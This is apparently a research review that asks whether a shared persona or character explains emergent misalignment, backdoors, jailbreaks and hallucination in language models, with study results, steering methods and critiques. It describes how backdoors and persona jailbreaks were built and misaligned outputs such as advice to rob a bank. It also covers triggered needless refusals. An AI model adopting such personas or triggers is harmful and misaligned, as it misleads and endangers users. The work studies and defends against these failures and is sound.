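The idea gained support in 2025, when Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were malicious, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

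In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice suggests robbing a bank when a user needs money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

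### The toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model underlying GPT-4o. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and steered GPT-4o with each one. They ended up with ten that, when added, strongly produced misaligned answers. Subtracting these features made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

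Six of the ten features relate to sarcasm. The most effective is the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. The rise in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The rise was visible even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still gave no misaligned answers.

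The change was also easy to reverse. OpenAI reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score back to 0%. This suggests that the original fine-tuning had shifted the model to a persona it could already adopt, rather than taught it a new one.

But the toxic persona accounts for only part of emergent misalignment. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave misaligned answers, often mixed with garbled ones, even though the toxic persona feature was only weakly active.

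The same feature is active on some jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and used another model to pick out those that describe a rule-breaking character, as DAN prompts do. The feature's peak activation separated these from everyday instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from the other jailbreaks with one of 0.93. The second figure is evidence against a signature common to all jailbreaks, because a feature that was equally active on every kind would have had an AUROC of about 0.5.

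How researchers choose features also affects how closely personas and jailbreaks seem to be linked. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) first ranked features by how much they shifted in misaligned models, then prioritized those whose descriptions mentioned jailbreak instructions, uncensored personas or deceptive language. This is a sensible way to find useful features, but it means the connection to jailbreaks is partly a result of the selection.

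### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf ran a stricter causal test on Qwen2.5-14B, using directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this in four subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each.

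The four resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and chance is about 0.0008. A contrast between writing styles gave a higher overlap across subjects, 0.80, so high overlap is not specific to personas. But about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing the persona subspace from its activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, and removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of equal length had almost no effect.

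The second result is strong evidence that the subspace can cause broad misalignment. The first is harder to interpret, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been nothing to generalise. The study also covers only one model and does not test jailbreaks, backdoors or factual errors.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the alternative explanation that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes repeating the harmful fine-tuning while training the model to preserve each character's original questionnaire answers. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift in persona would be enough to explain its behavior.

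### Distance from the assistant

Leaving the default assistant character may itself make harmful answers more likely, even if the new character isn't a bad one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies a direction that runs from the default assistant towards other characters. A model played 275 roles, then answered harmful questions in the next turn. Its answers were harmful more often when its first reply lay further from the assistant. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The "demon" role gave more harmful answers than the "angel" role, although both lay about equally far from the assistant.

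The team also set a minimum for the model's position on this axis. If the activation's projection onto the axis *v* falls below a floor τ, the intervention adds enough of *v* to bring it back:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*v*ᵀ*h* − τ, 0)

With a floor of 5, an activation whose projection onto *v* is 2 gets 3*v* added, and one whose projection is 6 is unchanged. Applying such a floor cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. All the jailbreaks tested asked the model to play a character, so it is unclear how much the floor would help against jailbreaks that use an unreadable suffix.

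### Character as a latent variable

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, make the most direct case for a common cause. They argue that one learned disposition, which they call character, connects emergent misalignment, backdoors and jailbreaks.

Researchers had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 such answers per subject. The models showed the trained character on other subjects too, and the evil version lost almost none of its general knowledge.

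To build a backdoor, they used 500 examples with a trigger before the question and an in-character answer, and 500 with the same questions, no trigger and normal answers. Finally, they tested 100 harmful requests with prompts written for each character. The evil prompt, for example, describes the model as intellectually superior and free of ethical limits. The table shows how often the models gave usable harmful content.

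| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unaltered | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, trained on the character | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Llama, backdoored, with trigger | 89% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen, unaltered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, trained on the character | 81% | 45% | 81% |
| Qwen, backdoored, with trigger | 95% | 44% | 88% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. The effects are large, and they link training, triggers and prompts within the same models. But the prompts almost never worked on the unaltered models, so this is evidence about jailbreaks that exploit a trained-in character rather than ordinary jailbreaks, which succeed without that training.

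The link between persona directions and emergent misalignment is weaker than it seems. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in either model, although the same kind of data had made GPT-4o misaligned. Most of the effect came from training on openly malicious answers, and it is less surprising that a model trained to give malicious answers about health also gives them about cars.

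Su and colleagues measured character internally with an evil vector, which they built as a difference of average activations, following Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). They projected the Qwen models' answers onto this vector. Answers to successful jailbreaks scored much higher than answers to failed direct requests, and the backdoored model's score rose only when the trigger was present.

However, the successful answers contained harmful instructions and the failed ones were refusals, so content alone could explain the difference. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A better test would be to remove the evil vector before the model starts to answer and check whether both the trigger and the jailbreak stop working.

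Their results also give a reason to doubt that there is just one character dimension. Each trigger sharply raised its own trait but left the other two low. If all three traits depended mainly on one variable, a trigger for one should have raised the others. The hallucinating models complied with harmful requests almost as often as the evil ones, but the team projected only the evil models onto the evil vector, so it is unclear whether both kinds complied for the same internal reason.

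### An axis built from several behaviours

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tested whether using personas makes detectors transfer better. Mahadik and Skapars had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of these averages. They did the same with five sycophantic characters and five blunt ones, then combined both sets into a unified axis.

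The tests used five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. Some probes read the raw activations, and others only an activation's position on the first three persona components. The persona probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets, although they sometimes did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The unified axis also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy, especially where the raw probes had transferred poorly.

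Part of the gain may come from giving the probe fewer inputs rather than from the persona directions themselves. Each raw activation has 3,072 numbers, and the training sets had only 84 to 599 examples, so a raw probe could easily learn patterns that don't hold beyond those examples. Reducing the activation to three numbers lowers that risk. The team also plotted results for random directions and for the datasets' own principal components, which are fairer comparisons, but their stated conclusions compare persona probes with raw ones. The sycophancy test sets were also small, at 22 to 40 examples. With 20 examples of each class, the AUROC of a probe that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.09.

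A combined axis can improve transfer even if the behaviours have nothing in common. Suppose deception shifts activations by 2 along one direction and sycophancy shifts them by 2 along a perpendicular one, with a variance of 1 in every direction.

| Direction used for the score | AUROC on deception | AUROC on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.84 | 0.84 |

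The average direction does worse on deception and much better on sycophancy, which resembles the reported pattern of gains and losses. (The real probes had three components to work with, so one trained on deception could have gone back to the deception direction. Transfer between behaviours is therefore somewhat better evidence than this example implies.)

If these failures had a common cause, an axis built only from deceptive and honest characters should also detect sycophancy, jailbreaks and triggered prompts. The ten datasets did not include jailbreaks or triggered prompts. Even the sycophancy datasets split into two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters are real or a product of how they built the axis.

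### Backdoors with no bad character

Some backdoors fit the persona account well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes one where a formatting cue makes an otherwise normal model answer as Hitler. But an attacker can choose a backdoor effect that has nothing to do with character.

One such effect is a switch of output language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that this switch relies partly on the model's ordinary language heads. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced one trigger, a Latin phrase that switches the output to French, through the layers of a model. The trigger's signal reached the last token in the early layers, and the final layer turned it into French. In many of the layers between, a probe for French still classified the text as English. Neither study measured personas,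 but a route from trigger words to output language explains the behaviour without a persona.

The persona account is worth testing as a claim that the failures share a particular kind of persona, such as a reckless or malicious one. If we also explain the trigger by saying that it activates the persona of a French speaker, the account could fit any behaviour, since any behaviour can belong to some persona.

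Needless refusals are a harder case. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a model correctly answers that a bird's belly is brown, but refuses to answer when the trigger is present. A model that refuses everything looks more like an overcautious assistant than a malicious one. The trigger might well push the activation towards the careful end of an axis from careful to malicious. In that case, a monitor for malicious personas would classify the failure as safe behavior.

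The backdoor features that Mahmoud and colleagues found do not fill this gap, since their effects varied widely from one backdoor to another.

### Mistakes and fabrications

The hallucinating character in the study by Su and colleagues makes up facts deliberately. GPT-5's instructions were to use "entirely made-up facts" and show a disregard for truth. In one answer, it attributed a sore ankle to "Thermal Vascular Dysrhythmia" and recommended enchanted copper anklets. A model that gives the wrong length for an obscure river by mistake may not be playing such a character.

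Personas could still explain some errors that look like honest mistakes. In 2024, Joshi and others proposed that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer it could have corrected, because the context suggests a speaker who would get it wrong. This fits common misconceptions, which many people repeat, but not errors about facts the model never learned.

Character can affect whether a model admits that it does not know something, and two steering results from Wang and colleagues fit this. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts. It did not make the model less accurate on factual questions, but it did make it invent more answers about events after its training data ended, where the right response is to admit ignorance. However, adding the sarcasm and satire feature did reduce factual accuracy, so some personas can also produce plain falsehoods.

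Anthropic found that training a model on wrong answers to maths questions made it more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. This links the traits, but the rise in hallucination is weak evidence by itself, because Wang and colleagues saw hallucination increase with any fine-tuning, harmless or malicious.

NeuroCogMap's division between faulty representation and faulty control suggests a way to test which failures personas can explain. Researchers could sort the questions a model gets wrong into those it answers correctly when they are reworded and those it gets wrong in every wording. They would then steer the model towards a careful, honest persona, using a direction derived without any of these questions. If personas mainly affect control, steering should produce more correct answers in the first group but only more admissions of ignorance in the second.
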